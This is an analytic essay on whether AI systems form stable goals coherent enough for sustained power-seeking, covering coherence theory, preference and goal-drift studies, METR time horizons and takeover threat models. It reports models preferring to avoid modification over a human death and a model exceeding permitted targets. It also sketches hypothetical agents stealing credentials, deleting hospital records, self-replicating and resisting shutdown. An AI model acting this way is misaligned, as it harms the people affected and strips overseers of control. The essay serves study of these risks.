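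In her example, Assistant-Bot offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access, without the classes that justified the upgrade. Assistant-Bot might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it really wants the user to have gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

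The agent may notice the waste and correct itself, or its makers may correct it or select a version that wastes less. It may also lose out to more consistent competitors. Grace expects the resulting system to resemble the original with fewer conflicts. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting a precise series of twitches. Because it no longer undoes its own work, it will probably pursue its aims more effectively. She compares this to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans and would get further by keeping any one of them.

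She doesn't know how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans consistent over hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences.

Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If preferences are just patterns in behaviour, Shah's observation applies again. If they are something inside the agent, someone needs to say what that something is. Grace answers with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree on where to go. Neither car is moving, but the second contains a conflict that may soon make it move. The example works because we already know how to identify people's wishes, and identifying preferences inside a neural network is much harder.

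Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video-game character, who dies when the points run out. One can prove things about health points in games, and they have something to do with real health, but a doctor designing an artificial liver would learn little from trying to maximize its health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a similar score could still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought using utility to reason about how minds work was more like designing the liver.

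His objection mainly affects the idea that an agent will correct itself, because an agent can do that only if something inside it counts as a preference. The other two kinds of pressure require less of the agent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner has a reason to change the system whether or not it has preferences of its own.

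Shah replied that Grace had explained how a system with weak goals might develop stronger ones, but he had questioned the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all. Grace thought that, if that was his point, they agreed.

### Pseudo-agents

In her 2022 essay, Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards an outcome without maximising a utility function. Every real agent is one, since exact maximisation is impossible in practice. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that would renovate a house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

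"Weak pseudo-agents" are further from maximisers than humans are, but still make some outcome much more likely. The machine that tidies a house by reflex is one, and it has no tendency to become more consistent unless some of its reflexes make it examine and change itself. Grace also imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but don't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because their pattern of behaviour doesn't extend that far.

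Businesses want AI systems to work out how to reach an objective so that a person doesn't have to, which favours some goal-directedness. But if strong maximisers tend to cause damage when their goals are slightly wrong, buyers may prefer systems that pursue goals less strongly. Employers, too, often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

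Even a system that tries to become consistent may not succeed. In Grace's fruit example, the agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it is now indifferent between bananas, oranges and pears but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples.

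If the agent pays one unit of money for each swap to something it prefers, a trip round the loop now costs it two units instead of three, and a trader can still repeat the trip until the agent's money runs out. Reversing the agent's preference for pears over apples would have fixed the problem, but the conflict between oranges and pears gave it no reason to choose that repair. Grace guesses that unhelpful repairs are rarer than helpful ones, but says she doesn't know.

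### What capability implies

A system that reliably completes difficult tasks can't undo its own work so often that the tasks fail. Capability therefore implies some consistency within those tasks, and developers who measure costs will probably reduce the waste they can see. But a capable system's choices need not all fit a single ranking, and it may pursue different goals for different users. A language-model agent could use computing time very efficiently on every job and still seek wider network access on only some of them.

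Grace suggests that competition probably favours consistency about resources that help a system survive, even in systems with little else that resembles preferences. Money and computing time are easy to count, and a system that wastes them will cost its owner more than a rival would. A system under this pressure could therefore become quite consistent in how it handles some forms of power while remaining inconsistent about what the power is for.

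## Do present AI systems have stable, unified goals?

Theory doesn't settle how consistent capable systems will be, so the question needs experiments. In most of these, researchers test language models by asking the same question many times, offering choices between outcomes, or assigning a goal and checking whether the model keeps pursuing it. Large models tend to rank very different outcomes in a similar order each time, and newer models keep to an assigned goal better than older ones. But their finer preferences shift with context, and their mistakes on long tasks vary a lot between attempts. Whether a model with this mix of behavior has a stable goal also depends on what "the model" refers to.

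### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An AI system might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because its behaviour doesn't further any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

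error incoherence = variance / error

For a set of tasks, the team adds up the variance and the error separately, then divides the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means none of its error is systematic.

Suppose a coding agent writes a program that must pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If it fails all 30 attempts, its error is 1, all from bias, so its error incoherence is 0. If it fails only three, its average score is 0.9 and its error is 0.1. Bias squared accounts for 0.01 of that error and variance for 0.09, so its error incoherence is 0.9.

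The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were recent models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In nearly every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

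Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the team divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts had much higher error incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the result, but something else about the questions still might. A longer argument could make several answers to a question look plausible when a short one may support only one. The variety of answers would then come from the question and would not show that the model had lost track of its aim.

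Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning doesn't always make errors less consistent.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this last trend was noisy. The team also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

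Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What the measure leaves out

The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because more than 99.9% of its error comes from variance. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The coding example has a similar problem, because error incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the pass rate. An agent that improves from passing half the time to passing 90% of the time therefore becomes more "incoherent". This can't explain why error incoherence rose on long software tasks, though,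 because models generally did worse on those.

The critic also pointed out that a model hiding a harmful goal would try to give the desired answers during testing, so its remaining mistakes could look random and the goal would not show up as bias. Another commenter observed that skilled players of some games vary their moves on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose rock would soon start losing. The tasks in the study had correct answers, so this objection applies less to the results themselves than to extending them to open-ended work.

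One defender of the study replied that a very capable system with a wrong goal should fail the same way each time, because it would know which action served that goal. Inconsistent errors would then be evidence against such a goal. But the defender considered the evidence about much more capable systems extremely weak.

A member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, although they still expect inconsistent failures on long tasks.

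A model could have a stable goal and still show high error incoherence if it lacks the skill to achieve that goal reliably, just as an archer with an unsteady hand may aim at the same target every time and still scatter arrows around it. The study is therefore good evidence that models' mistakes vary between attempts, but much weaker evidence about whether their goals do.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

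Asking a model what it prefers is a more direct test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer from each of many pairs. They then found the utility scores that best predicted each model's choices, allowing every score some random variation.

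The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop that makes a money pump possible. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

This structure is hard to reconcile with the idea that models pick answers at random. But the method hides some kinds of instability. The team asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. The random variation in the scores can also mask other inconsistencies.

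Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the same collection, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between every version and 30 unrelated statements. As the versions improve, a model should never become less likely to choose them over the same statement. For instance, if it prefers curing a mild disease to some other outcome, it should also prefer curing a fatal one.

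Models met this standard in 59.5% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% with reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning, below the 74.3% of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so coherence did not simply increase with size. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered that of GLM-4.5.

The models could tell which versions were better, choosing the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly. Their choices also generally moved in the right direction as the versions improved. The test is strict, since a single small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, but it also passes a model whose choices don't change at all. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little between versions, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity.

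### How much does context matter?

A model's preferences can also depend on the task it is doing when asked about them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and without any writing task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

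The models' trade-offs changed more across contexts. The utility scores can be used to calculate how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was about two and a half times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

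Rewording alone usually mattered less than changing the task. In a related test in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, and paraphrasing did so in 10%. But wording can have a large effect on some problems. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote that set individual interests against those of a group. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under the other. The result of the vote depends on what other voters do, so a model could reasonably treat the wording as a clue to how they will choose. Even so, an observer who had seen only the choices made under one description would have badly mispredicted those made under the other.

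One well-designed test is probably enough to establish whether a model prefers a cure for a disease to a sum of money, but it is not enough to establish how much risk the model would accept to avoid modification.

### The newest models

The most recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a November study of models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. The basic question offers a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. The study varied the certain amount to find where a model switches from the gamble to the sure thing. A model that chooses only by average payoff switches at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one switches at a smaller amount.

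The team then reworded the question in dozens of ways that shouldn't change the answer. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved. Opus 5 was less stable, and its switching point moved by about a token and a half depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. (The study's text calls Opus 5 more stable, but higher numbers in its results mean more variation.) OpenAI's models generally became more stable from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6.

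Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. This would explain the stability, since arithmetic gives the same answer however the problem is worded. It would also make the stability less informative about goals, because a system can give consistent answers without wanting anything, as a pocket calculator does.

The size of the stakes still affected these models' choices. At stakes of $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5% to about 15%. Tests with only small sums would not have revealed this shift. It could still fit one consistent set of preferences, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has millions.

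Five of the nine models in this part of the study also chose differently depending on whether the choice was for themselves, a human or another AI system, and all five were most cautious for humans. Opus 5, for instance, switched to the guaranteed option at about 8 tokens for a human and about 9 for itself. A person can coherently be more careful with a client's money than with their own, so this is better evidence of sensitivity to context than of confusion. The team cautions that choices between gambles may not predict what a model does as an agent.

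### Keeping a goal during a long task

An agent has to act on a goal as well as state one. An agent that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities to reach a goal. It estimates those abilities from smaller subtasks, then checks whether the model uses them in the whole task. A model that can take repeated measurements to improve an estimate, but stops after one, is less goal-directed than one that keeps measuring.

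*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds tests in which the environment changes or the agent has several goals, and examines the model's internal representations as well as its actions. Such tests can show how strongly a system pursues a goal someone has given it, but not whether it has any goal of its own that would persist into the next task.

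When an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, researchers call this goal drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions told each model to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to reduce emissions instead. The team measured drift as follows:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

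Here A is the money in investments that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in investments that work against it, and T is the total budget. Drift is 0 if all the money serves the goal, 0.5 if the model splits it equally, and 1 if all of it works against the goal.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely drifted. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, the non-reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B went further in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift across the experiments.

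Some of this may reflect unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. In other runs, models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones. This looks more like pursuing a goal incompletely than changing it.

In another experiment, the team changed the goal from profit to reducing emissions after 15 steps. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept maximising profit. They had drifted completely from their instructions, but an observer who saw only their trades would have called their goal very stable. A model that resists drift may also be harder to correct, as Menon and colleagues point out, so stability is not always a safety advantage.

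These agents were from 2025, and results over 30 steps are weak evidence about tasks with hundreds. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still treated drift as a problem for long tasks. Each action may look sensible on its own while the series moves away from the goal, so drift is hard to notice in time. The paper's remedy is a second agent that learns to detect and correct drift.

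### Which thing would have the goal?

Most of these studies attribute preferences to "the model". This could mean the trained weights, the large set of numbers that training produces and that a company may use in millions of conversations. It could also mean a single conversation, including its full transcript; the character that the model plays (such as a helpful assistant); or a group of copies running at the same time.

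The language-model agent discussed earlier seeks wider network access on only some of its repair jobs. If the goal belongs to the weights, it isn't stable, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. At most, the weights have a disposition that some situations bring out. But if each conversation has its own goal, the goal of wider access might be stable in the conversations where it appears and absent from the others.

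The study of error incoherence mainly provides evidence about a model's weights. In one example, which Hägele and colleagues chose because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt. This is evidence that its weights don't determine a single attitude to that question. It doesn't show whether Sonnet 4 would have stuck to its answer for the rest of any one conversation.

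The takeover experiment separates the influence of the weights from that of the conversation more directly, because a model with different weights took over halfway through and continued from the same transcript. When Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift, the transcript partly guided its behaviour. The original instructions influenced GPT-5.1 more than another model's trades did. So the best place to look for a goal may differ between models.

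#### Characters

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a language model's conversation as role play. In one of their examples, a model playing twenty questions is supposed to have an object in mind but need not have settled on one. If a user regenerates the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. As Ajayi and colleagues describe this view, a model is closer to a huge collection of possible characters than to one individual with a stable identity.

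If that is right, inferring the weights' goals from one conversation is like inferring an actor's wishes from one role. The experiments on context would also need to be read differently. Trhlik and colleagues did not tell their models to be anyone else, but a video script has to be written in its presenter's voice. They also did not try to separate changes in a model's own preferences from changes in its guess about what the user wanted. Sonnet 4.6's ranking of AI modification above a human death might therefore reflect the preferences of an imagined essay writer.

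More recent work gives characters a larger role. Ajayi and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 which suggest that characters, or personas, are tied to stable patterns inside the model that connect many aspects of its behaviour. Such a character could bring the same goal to every conversation, even if no memory passed between them. If users usually meet the character that seeks wider access, its goal could be quite stable, although the weights can also produce characters without that goal.

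Whether a system's goals count as stable also depends on how many individuals we count. Ajayi and colleagues mention the idea that someone whose values change radically has, in a meaningful sense, become a different person. By that standard, weights that produce different values in different contexts might support several individuals with stable goals. Another observer could see one individual with unstable goals, even if everyone agreed on what the system does.

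#### Copies

A group of copies has a unified goal only if the copies don't work against each other. Copies share the same weights, but one may be negotiating for a buyer and another for the seller. Even copies with identical instructions may disagree, as those of Sonnet 4 did when asked about disconnection. If one copy of the network agent obtains a password that no other copy ever uses, the group has hardly pursued access together, even if that one copy was pursuing it.

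A group can also be more consistent than its members. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, because random differences cancelled out. But a group can also be less consistent than its members, as with the company board that voted by majority. Which of these happens depends on how the copies combine their decisions, and tests of a single copy don't measure that.

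The same ambiguity affects questions about self-interest. In one version of the gambling test, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that winning more tokens would give the recipient extra processors for future tasks. Opus 5 was more cautious when the recipient was the model "itself". But a conversation that is about to end has no future tasks, so the recipient would have to be something that outlasts it, such as the weights, a recurring character or later copies. Opus 5 was just as cautious when the processors would go to another AI system, so its caution is not evidence that it especially cares about its own computing power.

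## How much coherence does sustained power-seeking need?

To seek power over a long period, a system has to complete a plan for gaining it and then keep it while people try to take it back. Neither task requires choices that fit one consistent set of preferences. Both depend more on something like Carlsmith's condition of adequate execution coherence, which requires a system's later behaviour to carry out its earlier plan. No experiment has found how much of this coherence is enough, but simple arithmetic shows what that amount depends on.

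### A plan with 100 steps

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and at each step the system has a 1% chance of a lapse that ends the plan, either because it makes a mistake or because it turns to something else. If lapses are independent, the system has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing the plan.

Now suppose the system notices and repairs nine in ten of its lapses. The chance that a given step ends the plan falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completion rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general:

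chance of completion = (1 − p × (1 − r))^n

Here p is the chance of a lapse at each step, r is the share of lapses the system repairs, and n is the number of steps. For a system that lapses on 1% of steps, the formula gives these results:

| Share of lapses repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A system can therefore be fairly erratic from one step to the next and still complete a long plan if it keeps returning to that plan. To detect a lapse, it needs something to compare its behaviour with, but a written to-do list might be enough. A change in the goal itself is harder to repair, because a system with a different goal may not detect an error.

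The formula leaves out opposition. If operators also have a 1% chance of detecting and stopping the system at each step, its chance of completing the 100 steps falls from 90% to about 33%, even if it repairs nine in ten of its own lapses.

It also leaves out repeated attempts. If a plan has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 copies of a system each tried a plan that works one time in 1,000, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. But real attempts are rarely independent, and defenders may tighten security after the first failure.

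Models also tend to fail repeatedly at the same things. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly help with the mixed third. High error incoherence can be an advantage here, since a model whose mistakes vary between runs may not repeat the mistake that ended its first attempt.

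Unlike completing a plan, keeping power has no last step. If a system has a 0.1% chance of losing control on any given day, it has about a 69% chance of still being in control after a year, but less than a 3% chance after ten years. The system could lower that daily risk, however, by using the power it already has to make itself harder to remove, for example by paying for backup servers.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

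If recovering from setbacks matters so much, the ability to complete long tasks may itself be evidence of something like a goal. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) makes this argument. Soares says an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings or how the system works inside.

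His example, which he credits to Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if someone filled it with oranges, and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start talking about its goals. A chess engine already shows a narrow kind of wanting, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

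Soares argues that long real-world tasks require the same ability. Nobody can foresee every obstacle in a large engineering project, so a system that completes one must notice obstacles, find ways around them and return to its original target. A system that switched targets at each obstacle would rarely reach the one it started with. He considers the connection between long-task success and wanting almost a tautology, and says that such success without any increase in wanting would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

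He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system has to pursue *some* target to do well at long tasks, but not necessarily the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to have as many descendants as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing things such as food, warmth and friendship, which used to lead to descendants. An AI system might similarly learn goals that merely went along with success in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be an obstacle to those goals, and it would already be good at removing obstacles of that kind.

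The first claim is plausible largely because the definition requires so little. Grace's pseudo-agents, which push towards an outcome without maximising anything, would satisfy the definition to varying degrees. But the first claim supports execution coherence only within a single task, and the danger Soares describes depends on his second claim.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, objected that a system can be good at working out how to reach an outcome without pursuing any outcome itself. Suppose a user asks which action would produce the most X, gets an excellent answer, and then asks the same about Y. If the system answers just as well, it may just be good at predicting consequences, but if it keeps steering towards X, it has the kind of goal that matters for arguments about AI risk.

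Christiano accepted that language models could already find ways round obstacles when someone asked them to. But a user can change that sort of "wanting" by changing the instructions, whereas arguments about AI risk rely on goals that people can't control or test for. He thought Soares's argument moved between a sense of "wanting" in which any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, and one in which a system that wants something will undermine safety measures to get it.

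One answer to Christiano came from an earlier comment by Soares, who argued that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan in advance, with a branch for every possible surprise. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts, because it has to respond to the other player. A useful adviser on a long project would therefore have to keep reasoning as events unfolded, and people would need to make that ongoing reasoning safe.

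Critics replied that a user could ask for the next good action each time something changes, so the model would only ever answer short questions. A defender of Soares might point out that the model and questioner together still steer towards a distant target, and that companies want software to do the questioning. This is true, but it matters where the target is stored. Engineers can read and change a target written into the software in plain English, but neither is easy if training has put the target somewhere in the model's weights.

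Another critic imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of an AI system's work by how much it seems to help. Training on these ratings might produce a system that aims for good ratings in the next hour, regardless of how the project ends. The critic conceded that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results. But training on final results is expensive, even for tasks that take a few hours.

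A supporter of Soares answered differently, saying that a system that wants whatever its user tells it to want still wants something. Whether people can see and control its wants is a further question. On this view, the correlation in Soares's title holds, but much of the reason for alarm is gone. Christiano agreed that more capable systems are more likely to have wants, particularly for reward or something closely tied to it, but he doubted that long tasks were the cause.

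### How long are the tasks that agents complete?

When Soares wrote his essay, AI systems were poor at long tasks, and both sides could explain that evidence. METR has since measured how this ability has grown. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR expects an agent to complete half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs.

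In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

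The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

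These measurements matter for Soares's argument because METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. Agents that succeed at this keep returning to a target after setbacks, so they want things in Soares's sense much more than the models of 2023 did.

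A 50% success rate is still low for a plan that has to succeed. If lapses came at a constant rate, an agent that completed half of its 40-hour tasks would complete only a quarter of 80-hour ones and almost no year-long ones. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less. The GPT-5 results suggest that the rate is not constant and that an agent would do far better than these figures on some kinds of task and far worse on others.

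Agents also do worse outside the benchmark. In METR's new tests, models had to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times the observed length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam had to infer the benchmark figures from another index, so the exact ratios are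 uncertain, but OpenAI has also reported a gap between benchmark tasks and the work its employees assign.

This unevenness matters for power-seeking. METR's original tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so agents are strongest at the kind of work needed to break into a computer. Holding power against people trying to take it back involves more judgment, and the agent gets no automatic check on whether each move worked.

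Long tasks alone can't settle the dispute with Christiano, since in METR's tests someone assigns the target. A better test is whether an agent still respects its limits when they prevent it from finishing. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its public version's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

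Sol's result fits Soares's picture of a system that treats a restriction as an obstacle. Astra's result suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour while making models better at long tasks, which favours Christiano's view that a model can be good at long tasks without behaving this way. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so it covers a problem the company already knew about and provides less evidence about obstacles that nobody thought to test.

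### From useful power to catastrophic power

Even a very persistent system might not pursue much power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they discuss instrumental convergence:

- *Goal Realization:* certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
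- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because it is about whole agents rather than single goals. As Thorstad's bank example illustrates, an agent may refuse to sacrifice its other goals for one.

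Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish because it concerns how *much* power agents would pursue. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money to some extent, as most people do. Far fewer people would seek great power if it meant serious harm to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most people expect to fail, but also because they find the prospect unappealing. It is also not enough to show that an AI system's goals are slightly wrong. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned in a weak sense, but it would accept human disempowerment for the sake of tea only if it cared far too little about disempowerment or far too much about tea.

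A reviewer of Soares's essay similarly argued that a persistent AI system could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflict.

Inconsistency can undermine that protection just as it can undermine a plan to gain power. Suppose an agent's scruples hold 99% of the time, and it has 100 separate opportunities to take power it shouldn't have. It has about a 63% chance of taking at least one, by the same calculation that gave it a 37% chance of completing the plan. An incoherent system may therefore be more likely to grab power occasionally than a consistently scrupulous one, but less likely to keep it than a consistently ambitious one.

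Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also contains the words "if successful". An agent might pursue enough power to disempower humanity but fail because it loses track of its plan or meets defenders it can't defeat. An argument that humanity would be disempowered therefore has to show both that an agent would pursue this power and that it would succeed.

### Brief episodes and lasting control

Serious harm can take much less time than lasting control. In an afternoon, an agent could steal an administrator's password, copy a hospital's patient records and delete the originals. It would need to stick to its plan only for that long, and the best agents can already complete some technical tasks that take a working week. The records would still be gone if the agent then forgot its plan, so evidence that a model has no stable goals across conversations does little to rule out this kind of harm.

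The hospital's staff would respond by changing the passwords, disconnecting the affected computers, and calling the police. To keep control, the agent would have to anticipate some of these moves and recover from the others, possibly over months and through many separate conversations. It would have to pursue the same aim in each one. The agent could leave written instructions for its successors in later conversations, but a successor that read them might report them to the staff.

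Some short episodes blur this distinction because their effects are hard to reverse. An agent might spend an hour putting copies of itself on thousands of computers, and removing them could take years. Whether this amounted to lasting control would depend on what the copies did. If most of them went back to answering questions, people would face an expensive clean-up but not an organised opponent.

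A system can also keep power without much persistence of its own if other people make it hard to replace. Suppose a company hands its payroll to an agent and dismisses everyone who knew how to run payroll. The company may be unable to switch the agent off for months, even if the agent would not resist. Since the agent makes no effort to stay in place, Carlsmith's definition would not count this as power-seeking.

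## Can a system have goals just because describing it that way predicts what it does?

Deciding whether an agent is trying to keep its power requires deciding whether it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. On this view, people can call an AI system power-seeking without knowing how it works inside, and the system needs to be only coherent enough for those predictions to be reliable.

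### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of someone playing chess against a computer. He described three ways she could try to predict its next move. With the physical stance, she would work it out from the computer's circuits and the laws of physics, which would take far longer than the game. With the design stance, she would assume that the machine works as its makers intended and follow its program step by step, but a strong program examines too many positions for her to do this during a game. With the intentional stance, she would assume that the computer wants to win and understands the position, and then look for its best move.

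She learns nothing about how the machine works by taking the intentional stance, but it's the only one of these methods she can use in time. If a fuse blows, though, assuming that the computer wants to win won't help her predict what happens next.

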